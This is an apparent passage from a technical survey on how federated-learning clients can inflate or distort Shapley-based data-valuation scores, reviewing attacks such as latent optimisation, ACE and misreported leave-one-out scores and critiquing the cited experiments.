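Truth-Shapley is vulnerable to the shell company attack because it values each client's dataset as a unit. The Faithful Group Shapley Value prevents that attack, but it requires models trained on parts of a client's data, and data overvaluation exploits this requirement. A market that holds all the data can safely use the Faithful Group Shapley Value because sellers take no part in the retraining. A federated server that relies on clients to retrain would need Truth-Shapley together with identity checks.

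### Clients that report the scores

Some servers use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined update. Only the client can then work out what the shared model would be without its own update, so it has to calculate and report its own leave-one-out score and can lie about it.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose a score called Everybody-Else, which is based on the average of the other clients' reports. Each client reports the difference in performance between the shared model and a model with only its own update, and the difference between a model without its update and the starting model. Both differences indicate what the other clients achieved together. In tests with nine clients on four image datasets, the resulting rankings had correlations of 0.89 to 0.95 with a Shapley-based ranking.

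Jaramillo Velez and colleagues say that no client can influence its own score, but they acknowledge that a client can lower the others' scores by reporting values that are too low. Doing so also raises the client's own final score, because the server rescales the scores to add up to the model's total value. If one of three equal clients reports zero, it halves the other two clients' scores before rescaling, and its own share rises from a third to a half. To counter this, Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest using the median report or looking for anomalous reports. *TRIP-Shapley (2025)* studies a version of the problem in peer-to-peer training, where dishonest clients can cooperate to inflate one another's scores.

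### Generating images of missing classes

The synthetic examples in Gao and colleagues' attack, called latent optimisation, come from a pre-trained image generator, which turns a list of numbers $z$ into pictures. In each round, the client chooses classes that are rare or missing in its own data and adjusts $z$ to minimise

$$\big[1-\cos(g(z),g^\dagger)\big]+\big|\,\lVert g(z)\rVert-\lVert g^\dagger\rVert\,\big|+\ell(z).$$

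Here $g(z)$ is the gradient of the training loss on the generated pictures, and $g^\dagger$ is an estimate of an honest gradient. The cosine term makes the pictures push the model in the direction it is already moving. The length term keeps the size of the push ordinary. The final term, the usual classification loss, ensures that the model still recognises the pictures as their intended classes. The client then trains on a mixture of real and generated pictures. Before sending its update, the client limits the update's length and adjusts the update if it looks too different from honest ones.

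Gao and colleagues describe $g^\dagger$ inconsistently. In their threat model, the client estimates it from the difference between two successive shared models, but their algorithm uses the median of the honest clients' updates, which the client can't access. The attacker in the experiments may therefore have had more information than the threat model allows. The printed difference also points in the direction the weights moved, which is opposite to a gradient, so one of the signs must be wrong.

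The experiments used FedSV and ten clients, each with about 3,000 images from some of the classes. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing. The attacker ranked last when it behaved honestly.

| Dataset | Network | Share with attack | Rank with attack | Accuracy when honest | Accuracy with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 16.8% | 2 | 76.8% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 7.6% | 6 | 70.1% | 77.2% |
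| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 11.6% | 4 | 71.6% | 69.7% |
| FashionMNIST | ResNet-18 | 7.4% | 6 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| FashionMNIST | WRN-28-10 | 8.9% | 7 | 64.5% | 60.1% |
| FashionMNIST | VGG-16 | 10.7% | 5 | 73.2% | 69.6% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 9.3% | 6 | 84.1% | 81.2% |
| SVHN | WRN-28-10 | 9.5% | 7 | 75.7% | 77.7% |
| SVHN | VGG-16 | 12.6% | 6 | 83.5% | 81.1% |

When the attacker behaved honestly, its share was 5.5% with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and at most 0.01% in the other eight cases. Gao and colleagues subtract the lowest client's score from every client's score before calculating shares, so the lowest client should get zero however much it contributed. The near-zero shares therefore don't show that the attacker's data was worthless. The 5.5% share doesn't fit this description, because the attacker was in last place there too. Even with the attack, its share was below an equal share of 10% in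 five of the nine cases.

Gao and colleagues also adapted the Shadow and Outlier Attacks to federated learning. From last place, the client rose to sixth with an 11.3% share under the Shadow Attack, eighth with 8.0% under the Outlier Attack, and fourth with 15.5% under latent optimisation. The shared model was also more accurate with latent optimisation than with either of the other attacks. The Shadow and Outlier Attacks probably raised the client less because the server scores a whole update, so local training and averaging can dilute the effect of a few high-scoring examples.

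Geometric trimming, the only defence tested, excludes updates that lie far from the rest. It caught the attacker in at most 2% of rounds, compared with 10% for random guessing. As with ACE, the attacker had designed its update to resemble the others.

### Has the client earned its higher score?

Overall accuracy changed by between −4.4 and +7.1 percentage points under the attack, and it fell in six of the nine cases. Gao and colleagues nonetheless call it "nearly unchanged", which would suggest that the extra credit is false. They don't report how much accuracy varies between runs, so chance could explain some of the changes.

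With WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 77.2%, so the client may have deserved to move up to sixth place. Its generator had learned from images like those in the task and could have supplied useful information that the client's own data lacked. A hospital consortium might still object to synthetic scans, but because of where the data came from rather than how it was scored.

The increase in the client's share is harder to justify for the same network on FashionMNIST, where accuracy fell from 64.5% to 60.1% while the share rose from zero to 8.9%. Even this doesn't prove that the share was too high, because a marginal contribution compares the model with one trained without the client, while Gao and colleagues compare it with one trained with the client behaving honestly. If accuracy would have been 55% without the client, the client deserved some credit.

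A better test would include one run without the client and another in which the client generated pictures of missing classes using only the classification loss. If those pictures produced the same accuracy and score as the full attack, the credit would reflect useful synthetic data. If the full attack scored higher without making the model more accurate, the extra score would be inflation. Gao and colleagues ran only the opposite test, in which the client sent an update in the reference direction with no generated pictures. The client rose from last place to seventh, compared with fourth under the full attack, so part of the gain seems to come from copying the direction of the other clients' progress.

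The case against ACE is clearer, because the client sends a prediction that the server could calculate from past models. The shared model sometimes improves slightly, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the prediction replacing an update learned from poor data, but leaving the client out might have worked just as well.

Such a client can raise its leave-one-out score by taking a longer step. In the one-weight example, suppose nine honest clients each send 0.144. The attacker predicts two rounds ahead and sends 0.230, which moves the average slightly closer to the best weight. Removing the attacker makes the model worse, so the attacker's score is positive. Removing an honest client increases the attacker's share of the average, which makes the model slightly better, so every honest client's score is negative. The server itself could have made the same progress by enlarging the average.

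Pejo and colleagues study a more powerful client that knows the validation data, sees every other update before sending its own, and searches directly for the update with the highest score. On census data split evenly among five clients, this roughly doubled the client's Shapley-based score in one round. Because the score measures improvement on the validation data, the search also tends to improve the shared model. Pejo and colleagues regard it as an attack on the fairness of the rewards rather than on the model. However, the client needed the whole validation set, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new data.

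Their attack on a rival's score needed only 1% to 3% of the validation set. The change in the rival's score is plainly unearned, since the rival sends the same update with or without the attack.
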